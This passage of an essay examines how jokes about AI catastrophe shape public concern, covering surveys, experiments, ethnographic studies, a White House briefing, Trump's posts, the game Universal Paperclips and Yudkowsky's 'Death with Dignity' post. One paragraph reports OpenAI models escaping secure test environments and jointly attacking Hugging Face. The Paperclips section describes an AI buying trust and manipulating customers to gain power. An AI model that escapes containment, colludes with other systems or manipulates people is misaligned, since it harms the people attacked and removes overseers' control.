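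For people who know all this, the shoggoth is a quick way to bring up an unsolved problem. An engineer can post it under the announcement of a charming new chatbot, and colleagues will understand that charm is not evidence of safety. The shoggoth works better for this than the overlords joke, which has no technical content. But people can easily grow fond of a cartoon monster. Cohn described strategists giving friendly names to frightening things, including a missile defense system called BAMBI, and she suspected that this made them more comfortable with their work. A newcomer like Tom would see only a monster and might reasonably conclude that AI researchers believe they have built one.

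Nobody can tell from the shoggoth drawing whether it makes AI developers more careful or more comfortable. Research on nuclear workers can't settle this either, because the weapons scientists Gusterson studied were sure that nobody would ever use their weapons, while AI companies want as many people as possible to use their products. Some AI company staff also say openly that the technology could kill everyone. To find out what the joke does, an observer would have to spend months inside an AI company and watch what people did after someone posted the shoggoth, especially whether anybody raised the same worry at the next meeting about releasing a model.

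## Surveys and studies of jokes about AI

Pollsters have asked people why they say "please" to chatbots. Researchers have tested a funny cartoon about self-driving cars, collected jokes about AI's mistakes, and studied older comedy about computers. This evidence is about AI itself, so readers don't have to extrapolate from studies of hurricanes or hydrogen bombs. None of these researchers measured whether a joke made AI seem more or less dangerous to the people who heard it.

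### Thirty-one polite Americans

In December 2024, Future, the publisher that owns TechRadar, surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom about their politeness toward AI. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported that 18% of polite American users were polite in case there is ever an AI uprising. The other 82% said it was simply nice to say "please" and "thank you".

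That 18% comes to very few people, as the American figures show.

| Group | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Americans in the survey | | 510 |
| Those who use AI | 51% of the Americans | 260 |
| Those who are polite to it | 67% of the users | 174 |
| Those who cite an uprising | 18% of the polite users | 31 |

These 31 people make up about 12% of the American AI users and 6% of all the Americans in the survey. The same calculation for the United Kingdom gives about 28 people, or 5%. The 12% is a share of AI users, but TechRadar's summary reports it as a share of all respondents, and GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* reports it as a share of polite users. Even the correct figure is imprecise, because a random sample of 260 users would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

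It is also unclear what the 31 people meant. TechRadar took them literally and wrote that they fear the consequences of being rude. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, about the same survey by the same publisher, called the answer "clearly playful". Neither gave evidence beyond the answer itself.

People might choose that answer because they are frightened or because it was the funniest option on the list. Even a sincere answer is weak evidence of how likely someone thinks an uprising is, since a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand might still think it worth the small effort of typing "please".

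Tom's Guide divides users into 55% who are polite, 12% who are polite because of a possible uprising, 20% who skip manners for efficiency and 13% who think AI doesn't deserve them. These add up to 100%, so people apparently had to pick one of four answers. If so, the respondents only agreed to a joke that Future wrote, and the survey can't show how many would have thought of it themselves.

Future could have learned more by asking all its respondents how likely they thought an uprising was. If the people who cited an uprising gave higher estimates than other polite users, at least some of them probably meant it.

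Talker Research got a much higher figure by asking a vaguer question. In June 2024, it surveyed 2,000 Americans from online panels that people join for small rewards, and 39% thought that our past behavior toward AI would one day be "taken into account somehow". This could mean a vengeful machine, a company that keeps records of its customers' chats, or a chatbot that gives pleasant users better answers. Asked why they were polite to AI, 68% of polite users said that it was just their way and 29% said that everyone deserves manners, human or not. Many people who expect their behavior to be taken into account may therefore be polite for some other reason.

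Respondents' own words are more informative than multiple-choice answers. In March 2026, Talker Research surveyed 2,000 American office workers who use AI, and one said they wanted to make a good impression now for "when our robot overlords take over". The pollster called this "survival humor". The phrase is a stock joke from *The Simpsons*, which supports that reading, but people who are really frightened use stock jokes too, as Ruth does with her paperclips. Talker Research did not report how common such answers were.

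### A cartoon about two cars

In October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alexandra Frank, a doctoral student at the University of Georgia, and three colleagues ran an experiment on jokes about AI. They showed 2,212 American adults one of four versions of a Twitter post by a fictional scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon. Each version included a drawing of two self-driving cars.

University of Georgia's *Using humor in communication helps scientists connect, build trust* describes four versions of a drawing of cars. The plain version comes with facts about the technology. In the satirical version, one car adjusts its driving as another approaches, and the caption says this is no problem unless "the slab of meat inside interferes with its A.I. mode". In the other two, the cars talk like people, stating the facts in one and telling the joke in the other.

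The slab of meat in the joke is the passenger. The joke is about traffic, but the car bears no grudge, so it is closer to Bostrom's machine than a robot overlord is.

People found all three humorous versions funnier than the plain one, and the joking cars funniest. But the differences were small, and the version people saw accounted for only about 1.3% of the variation in how funny they found the post.

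People who found the post funnier also liked Devon more and considered the post a more legitimate source of scientific information. Both ratings were about half a point higher for each extra point of mirth on a seven-point scale. Physics Today's *Humor helps convey science, study suggests* (2025) cautions that the research can't show that humor caused the better ratings, and someone who already likes scientists may laugh more easily at a scientist's joke.

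The result still counts slightly against message discounting, since the people who laughed most were not the ones who dismissed the post. But across all versions, people rated the post's legitimacy as a source at an average of 3.39 out of 7, below the midpoint. The University of Georgia therefore went too far when it claimed in its press release that people took whatever the funny scientist posted as fact.

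Frank and her colleagues warn, based on earlier research, that a joke that falls flat can make the whole message seem less appropriate and less legitimate. According to the press release, the researchers also found that too much sarcasm makes a scientist less credible, but this experiment can't have shown that, because the team used only gentle satire to avoid a backlash. Frank also worries about jokes that succeed, because humor could "substitute fact when something is untrue". Someone with a good joke about AI doom could gain undeserved credibility whether they believed in the danger or dismissed it.

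The experiment did not measure how dangerous people thought AI was. The team asked people about their attitudes to AI before they saw the post, but afterwards reported only on mirth, likability and legitimacy. Repeating those questions might have shown whether the post made anyone more nervous about AI.

### Six fingers and a dog called Enapio

In *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery*, the Serbian ethnographers Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026) defend ridicule of AI and its users, not of people who warn about AI. They argue that mocking AI does not soften people's perception of its risks, and that mockery can express more realistic risks than fear of an apocalypse does.

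Researchers gathered jokes about AI's errors in 2024 and 2025 from Facebook, Instagram and popular lists of "AI fails", and had about fifty left after removing duplicates. Some of the jokes are about the errors themselves, such as a Google chatbot recommending gasoline to spice up spaghetti sauce, or pictures of people with six fingers.

In other examples, people trick AI into making a mistake. One user asked ChatGPT about the breed of the dog Enapio in a song by the Serbian singer Ana Bekuta. The song has no dog, but the user had moved the spaces in the words "pa se napio", which mean that somebody got drunk, to make "pas Enapio", or "the dog Enapio". ChatGPT replied that Enapio was a mixed breed.

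The remaining jokes are about people who trusted AI too much, such as a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented and two people in Canada who needed rescuing after they used it to plan a hike.

The ethnographers' argument is strongest for these last jokes. Someone who laughs at the lawyer may also learn to check whether the cases exist, which is a more useful lesson than anything in the overlords joke. But this is only a plausible guess, because the study had no respondents. The researchers did not ask people who had laughed at the lawyer how risky AI now seemed or whether they had started checking its answers.

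Some of Trifunović and colleagues' own material suggests the opposite about AI doom. One list they quote presents the failures it collects as proof that we are safe, for now, from robot overlords. They also write that such jokes call into question AI's supposedly enormous potential, and with it the apocalyptic threat.

Their explanation of the laughter also suggests that people laugh at AI only when it no longer seems threatening. They use the philosopher Noël Carroll's theory that a monster is frightening because it is harmful and doesn't fit our categories, like a zombie, which is both alive and dead. Without the harm, the monster is just a ridiculous mistake.

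The ethnographers reply that people can easily become afraid again once they remember that society is coming to rely on this faulty technology. But that is a fear of AI that works badly. Laughing at gasoline in the spaghetti sauce could make Tom warier of a chatbot's recipes and also more confident that something so stupid could never threaten humanity.

The fifty examples can't show which risks are more realistic either. The researchers searched for jokes with phrases such as "AI mistakes" and for apocalyptic warnings with phrases such as "AI doomers", so they were bound to find jokes about everyday errors. A lawyer's embarrassment in 2023 is good evidence that AI can mislead people, but little evidence of what a much more capable system might do later.

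AI has also advanced a lot since the researchers collected these examples. Image generators of those years often drew hands with six fingers, and someone who felt safe because of such mistakes would need another reason once AI stopped making them. The study cites critics who doubted that the technology of the time would lead to human-level AI, and their doubt looks less justified now than it did in 2024. Jokes about trusting AI too much may last longer, since people could check its answers less carefully as it makes fewer mistakes.

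### What older computer jokes were about

People joked about runaway computers long before chatbots became common. Mangrum's *The Comedy of Computation* discusses a 1961 poem by Felicia Lamport, who quoted the computing pioneer Norbert Wiener's warning that computing machines "may go out of control and cause widespread destruction". She then joked that scientists feared the machines would "make mincemeat of Wieners".

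Mangrum, a literature professor at MIT, reads the poem as lighthearted criticism of men who expect their machines to obey them. But Lamport also passed on Wiener's warning in plain words to readers who may never have heard it. Tom would have learned more from her poem than from Ruth's box of paperclips, though the pun would have done little to make him worry.

Mangrum finds gallows humor in "The Scarred Man", a 1970 story by Greg Benford in which computers have put three-quarters of the world's population out of work. At their meetings, a group of managers both tell jokes about computers and dream up schemes to break them. The narrator suggests that they joke because everyone is afraid of the machines. The story is fiction, so it shows only what Benford thought his readers would find believable.

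Companies have used jokes to make computers less frightening. When Steve Jobs presented the first Macintosh in January 1984, the computer told the audience never to trust a computer they couldn't lift, a dig at IBM. According to MIT's *Processing our technological angst through humor*, Jobs was using humor to ease people's concerns about computers, which many associated with the murderous HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Mangrum argues that comedy can make people more comfortable living in a computerized world and can also give them a way to object to it. A joke from a company that sells computers is more likely to make people comfortable than to help them object.

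Many of these jokes were about work rather than survival. Mangrum thinks that fears of human obsolescence are sometimes professionals' fears of losing their status, and he warns against treating a threat to office workers as a threat to human labor in general. Ken Jennings's remarks about losing to Watson included both a serious point about jobs and a joke about launch codes. Someone who jokes about robot overlords today may mainly be worried about being laid off, and a survey with questions only about an uprising would not detect that worry.

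Jokes about technology also date quickly. Mangrum told his interviewer, Salam (2025), that jokes about dial-up internet no longer make sense. He uses the term "Great Tech-Industrial Joke" for humor about the gap between the industry's grand promises and its results, as when a company claims to be saving the world and "we're just processing emails faster". Jokes about six-fingered hands belong to this type. They work only while the product disappoints, whereas people who fear AI doom worry that AI will become extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal.

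Mangrum told Salam that he found much of his material through conversations with colleagues and limited himself to American works. His book is therefore better evidence of the different ways people have used computer jokes than of how common each use was.

In *Laughing at robots*, Walsbergerová (2018) argues that jokes about AI don't relieve fear in some stories. Her main examples are two episodes of *Welcome to Night Vale*, a comic horror podcast about a town where every conspiracy theory is true. In "A Beautiful Dream", a school gets a superintelligent computer for Megan, a girl who was born as a grown man's detached hand. The computer takes over the building's electricity and traps people in dark classrooms. It asks Cecil, the local radio host, whether he loves it, then locks him in a closet after he politely answers that he hasn't given it much thought.

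According to the theory that laughter releases tension, Cecil's awkward answer should make listeners less anxious. Walsbergerová thinks the relief lasts only a moment, until they remember that something like this could happen. The jokes keep listeners unsure whether to be amused or afraid, which maintains the suspense.

Walsbergerová describes convincingly how the episode works, but she studied the scripts, not the listeners. Horror podcast writers want to keep their audience tense, while someone joking with a colleague usually doesn't want to make the colleague tense. In the experiments with unpleasant pictures, joking made people feel somewhat better, so her argument probably applies better to scary stories than to Ruth at the stationery cupboard.

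The episode also gives a misleading picture of the danger. The computer knows how Cecil has hurt Megan and warns him that "electricity remembers", which makes it the kind of conqueror that the polite ChatGPT user hopes to win over. The ending is funny because people defeat the computer by unplugging it, which a real superintelligence would supposedly prevent. A listener could finish the episode still uneasy about AI but with the wrong idea of what makes it hard to stop.

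### A worried public that still jokes

By late 2026, most Americans were concerned about AI. In a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

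Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that in 2021, 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026. In 2026, 9% were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

Joking about AI has not stopped most Americans from worrying about it, but the polls can't show whether people would have been more or less worried without the jokes. Concern jumped just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when jokes about being polite to it were also spreading. It is more likely that ChatGPT caused both the concern and the jokes than that the jokes caused the concern.

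The jokes could have calmed some people without visibly changing the national figures. If Future's survey was representative, about 6% of American adults cited an uprising. Even if doing so had removed all their concern about AI, the share of concerned Americans would have fallen by at most about six percentage points. A pollster could not have told whether jokes had caused a drop of that size.

People who worry about AI don't necessarily worry about AI doom. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his own. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The question about human control comes closest to AI doom, but people can think it is very important to prevent something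 they consider unlikely.

Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) found that 29% of adults thought first of chatbots and only 8% of robots and science fiction. In the same survey, about half of American adults said they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. The joke about robot overlords may survive as a familiar phrase among people who no longer picture a robot when they say it.

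The polls also can't show whether the people who joke are the people who worry. Worried people may joke to cope, or they may stay serious while unconcerned people make fun of them. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people how often they joke about AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they have done anything about it. Asking them again several months later would help show whether the joking came before or after a change in concern. The pollster would also need to ask whom the jokes were about, because otherwise Ruth, who jokes about her own extinction, would give the same answer as someone who laughs at her for believing in it.

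## Laughter in the public argument over AI catastrophe

Unlike a poll, a public exchange shows what happens right after a joke about AI. Anyone can see whom the joke was about, who laughed and what people said next.

### "Thank you for the drama"

At the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, a reporter said his question wasn't life or death and asked whether President Biden would go to a baseball game that season. Peter Doocy of Fox News then said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, referring to the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, and asked whether it would. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, mentioned AI principles the administration had published the previous October and a "comprehensive process" that was under way.

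Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's warning that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre and others laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She brought up the comprehensive process again. He asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, and she replied that the administration was taking AI very seriously and that Doocy had put things very dramatically. Someone asked whether anything could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, and the room laughed again. Jean-Pierre thanked Doocy for the drama and took another question.

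Doocy had made the joke himself when he said the end of humanity "does not sound good". The laughter made it easier for Jean-Pierre to avoid the one question of his that needed an answer, which was whether the warning was crazy. But she had already given the same vague reply to his first question, which nobody laughed at, so he probably lost little by joking. Earlier in the briefing, she had joked about a Republican leader's offer to bring soft food to budget talks with Biden and then discussed the budget at length, so joking didn't stop her from discussing a subject when she had something to say about it.

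The laughter helped end the discussion in the briefing room, but it also got the warning into the news and gave newspaper readers a reason to look at the story. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, put the laugh in the headline, then quoted the open letter and described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works.

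Two months later, a reporter asked a similar question without joking. Experts had warned in a signed statement the day before that AI could lead to human extinction, and the reporter asked whether the National Security Council took this seriously. John Kirby, its spokesman, said that there was both promise and peril and that "we're taking this extremely seriously". Nobody seems to have laughed, though Kirby said little more than Jean-Pierre had. The experts' signatures or the reporter's plain delivery may have made the question harder to laugh at.

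By September 2026, a press secretary would have found it much harder to dismiss the subject as one reporter's taste for drama, because the warning no longer came mainly from outsiders. OpenAI had reported that some of its experimental models had broken out of their secure test environments and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where people store code. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. Stocks fell, and the UN Security Council was preparing to discuss AI, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

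### A hoax is not a joke

In a series of posts on 14 September 2026, President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ.

Some readers may have found Trump's posts funny, but he used them mainly to deny the warnings, and he implied that people were spreading them dishonestly. Jean-Pierre's laugh had not committed the White House to a position, so Kirby could call the subject extremely serious two months later without contradicting her. Critics can test Trump's denial against evidence and hold him to it. His supporters can't dismiss it as "just a joke", so it may change more minds than a joke would.

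ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump supported his claim by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". It is reasonable to question the executives' motives. They might want rules that also bind their rivals, or they might be frightened.

Trump's posts came closest to ridicule when he wrote of a hoax in which "Robots will be marching into our Cities". ABC News reports that Amodei had instead feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Trump made the warning easier to laugh at by replacing that scenario with one from a film.

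### A game without a villain

The browser game *Universal Paperclips* lets players discover how a machine could destroy everything without hating anyone. Frank Lantz, a professor of game studies, released it in October 2017. Two million people had played it by the time he gave an interview about its success, according to *2017*, an essay from a series on fifty years of text games.

The game begins with a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip", which makes one paperclip per click. The player, in the role of an AI, sells the paperclips, adjusts the price, and buys more wire and then machines that make paperclips automatically. With enough profit, the player can buy computing power and use it for research projects. The early projects are harmless, such as better wire extrusion or a catchy advertising jingle.

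The more people trust the AI, the more computing power it can have, so it benefits from doing them favors. World peace earns 12 units of trust, and a cure for male baldness earns 20. Another project uses up one unit of trust and influences customers with "neuro-resonant frequencies". Eventually the AI has a monopoly and all human activity serves paperclip production. Its drones then turn the planet itself into wire, using 5.9 octillion grams of matter, roughly the mass of the Earth. Finally it sends self-copying probes into space and turns the whole universe into about 30 septendecillion paperclips, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

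The player never has to decide to wipe anyone out, because each step is only the next upgrade. A player who cures baldness to get more computing power sees why an AI's good behavior might not prove that it is safe. The shoggoth drawing expresses the same worry, and the game puts the player in the role of the masked AI.

Lantz wanted players to notice their own behavior. They are intelligent, he pointed out, yet "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal to make paperclips". This is a good reply to people who think a truly intelligent machine would realize paperclips are pointless, because the players realize it and keep clicking. But players also have other goals, so they can stop. The game does not show that anyone would build a machine with only one goal. Nor does it show that such a machine could outwit people in real life, since Lantz wrote the game's rules so that it could.

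Late in the game, the AI has a control problem of its own, which makes the game more informative than the overlords joke. Probes work better if the player gives them more independence, but some then drift from the mission and attack the others, and these attackers eventually number in the billions.

Yudkowsky praised the game in Wired for helping people understand what it is like to be something very unlike a human. Other players took different lessons from it. *2017* recounts that one critic saw a parallel with capitalism, and that a writer for Vice wondered what their fixation on the game revealed about their own mental state. Lantz called himself an optimist about AI in Bailiwick Express and said that a lot of people misunderstand Bostrom's point. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the two million players became more worried about AI.

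### What people share

AI safety campaigners also post memes and make comic videos, and views and shares are the easiest results for them to count. Research on war memes suggests campaigners should be careful with those numbers.

*Narratives of War* (Mejova, Capozzi and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,063 tweets with pictures or video from the first eight months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The tweets came from two Ukrainian government accounts and a popular independent meme account. The researchers labeled each tweet by whether it showed someone as a victim, hero, fool or villain. They estimated how many more retweets each kind got than tweets with no such story, allowing for differences such as the number of followers. The AI examples in the last column are only rough equivalents.

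| Role | Ukrainian example | Additional retweets | Rough equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Civilians whose house Russian bombs destroyed | 109% | A worker who lost a job to a chatbot |
| Hero | Farmers towing away abandoned Russian tanks | 40% | Jacob Coxon resigning from Anthropic |
| Fool | Incompetent Russian soldiers | 36% | An AI that draws six fingers on a hand |
| Villain | Russian pilots gloating as they kill | 32% | A robot overlord |

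Tweets about victims got about twice as many retweets as tweets without a story, and the most popular of them were not jokes. The meme account, which relied heavily on humor, rarely showed Ukrainians as victims. Once the researchers had accounted for a tweet's story and visual style, knowing whether it appealed to humor, pride or outrage hardly helped them predict how often it was retweeted.

This is awkward for anyone making memes about AI doom, because there are no victims to photograph yet. Posts about people who have lost their jobs might spread well, but job loss is a different problem from AI doom.

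The main government account never portrayed the Russians as fools. Mejova and colleagues explain that mocking an enemy as incompetent is counterproductive when asking for help. Jokes about gasoline in the spaghetti sauce may create the same problem for campaigners who want governments to act on AI, even though the Serbian ethnographers thought such mockery could express realistic risks.

The study also compared retweets with support for Ukraine. Countries whose users retweeted more per person gave more aid as a share of their economies (a correlation of .79, or .47 without the outliers, which were mostly countries bordering Russia). But in a survey of 30 European countries, public support for financial aid had no clear relationship with retweets. Users in countries that gave more aid were relatively more likely to share tweets about villains, though a different story was the most widely shared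 overall. These correlations don't show that the tweets caused anything, because people living next to Russia had good reason both to share them and to want their governments to help.

One of the government's most successful memes presented "living next to Russia" as the worst kind of headache. Its author wanted to explain to distant audiences that Russia was the problem. The meme had 55 million views, but some of those viewers already agreed, and others may just have liked a joke about headaches.

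### An April Fool's joke about giving up

In his 2022 April Fool's Day post about MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to work out how to make AI safe, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Much of the confusion came from the word "dignity", which Yudkowsky defined mathematically. If the probability that humanity survives is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds is worth one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million earns one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to about 67%. Yudkowsky joked about a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", where both numbers are slightly above zero but round down to it.

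The definition makes "dying with dignity" mean almost the opposite of what it usually does. A person earns dignity only by making survival more likely, so giving up earns none. When an imaginary questioner in the post asks whether dignity means accepting death without a fight, Yudkowsky answers, "Don't be ridiculous." He thought people with almost no hope could keep working if they counted small improvements instead of expecting to win.

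Near the end, another imaginary questioner asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!", then tells the questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. He had just explained that he wanted to give people who might react badly "an easy line of retreat". He was deliberately letting frightened readers treat his warning as just a joke, which O'Callahan worries about doing by accident.

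Readers left more than 500 comments. One said the post had brought them to tears, and another said it had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem. A third asked, "completely seriously", how to help with the new strategy. A colleague of Yudkowsky's explained that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes, and Yudkowsky endorsed the comment. A reader replied that it was no wonder people were confused by a post that joked about which parts of it were jokes.

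The colleague also corrected the idea that everyone at MIRI thought humanity's chance was below 5%. In a survey a year earlier, five researchers had put the chance of a bad outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Readers couldn't have learned about that disagreement from the announcement, whether or not they thought it was a joke.

Even people who understood what Yudkowsky meant by "dying with dignity" disagreed about whether the phrase helped. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* endorses the same strategy but renames it because "dying with dignity" makes most people think of terminally ill patients. An "out" is a card that could still save a losing player in *Magic: The Gathering*, and a good player plans for the chance of drawing it. Some readers objected that in *Magic* you can know what your outs are, while someone who thinks they have found the only way to save the world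 might do something reckless.

MIRI did not give up after the 2022 post. In a newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it was increasingly pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. It made public communication and policy its new top priority. Readers would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the 2022 post as a joke or to read it as a surrender.

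### Laughing and then taking it back

Yudkowsky planned his joke, but O'Callahan describes laughing in conversation. He might say that AI is wrecking education, but that it hardly matters because the children won't have jobs anyway, "hahaha", or that a superintelligence will kill everyone, "hohoho". He thinks it is "desperately important" for people to take these possibilities more seriously, so he now corrects himself after laughing.

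Joking and then correcting himself, as he does, might work better than not joking at all. The joke makes it easier to bring up the subject, and with the correction he tells the listener not to treat it as only a joke. Ruth could do the same by telling Tom, after he laughs at the paperclips, that she means it. None of the experiments on message discounting tested a joke followed by a retraction, and O'Callahan says only that he thinks people get the point.

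People could reasonably object that they shouldn't feel guilty about laughing, because the alternative is often silence. Butterick's *Domination* describes people rolling their eyes and saying "doomer" when someone explains the paperclip argument without a joke. A friend recently called Butterick a "religious zealot" for suggesting that chatbots were not a positive development for humanity. If earnest people get that response to such a mild remark, many will stop raising the subject. Doocy might not have asked about extinction at all if he'd had to keep a straight face.

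People can also raise the subject without joking. Butterick recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* makes the case in mild terms and never forecasts that AI will annihilate humanity, which Butterick thinks was probably a good rhetorical move. It also helps to cite respected people. The reporter who questioned Kirby could cite a statement by experts, and since September 2026 anyone can begin by mentioning what the head of Anthropic said. Jokes were probably more useful for raising the subject in early 2023 than they are now.

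### When ridicule is fair

Skeptics also have a case for laughing at predictions of AI catastrophe. Someone who predicts the end of the world should give reasons, and nobody has to rebut at length a prediction made without any. Laughing is quicker, and it can remind bystanders that a confident prediction still needs evidence.

A mocking comparison can also be a real objection. Butterick argues that an AI catastrophe would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefits. A skeptic might reply that, by the same reasoning, nobody should use a toaster in case it angers a vengeful god of bread. The serious point is that an argument that would forbid almost everything must be flawed. Butterick comes close to this objection himself when he notes that AI's supporters can reverse the calculation and conclude that slowing AI down is immoral. However, the objection doesn't answer someone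 like Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe is far from tiny.

One test of whether ridicule is fair is to remove the joke and see whether an objection to something people actually believe remains. Newport's joke about dinosaur fences passes, and people who expect superintelligence can answer him by giving their reasons. Trump's joke about marching robots fails, as does a US congressman's remark, which Butterick quotes, that the possible harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots rising up". Butterick agrees that a robot army is outlandish, since an AI would have simpler methods requiring fewer resources, but he still fears a catastrophe.

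Even fair ridicule makes it more embarrassing for the next person to ask whether the claim might be true. People also laugh at true claims that sound absurd, so listeners still have to look at the evidence. In March 2023, Doocy asked the right follow-up question, "But is it?", and Jean-Pierre didn't answer.
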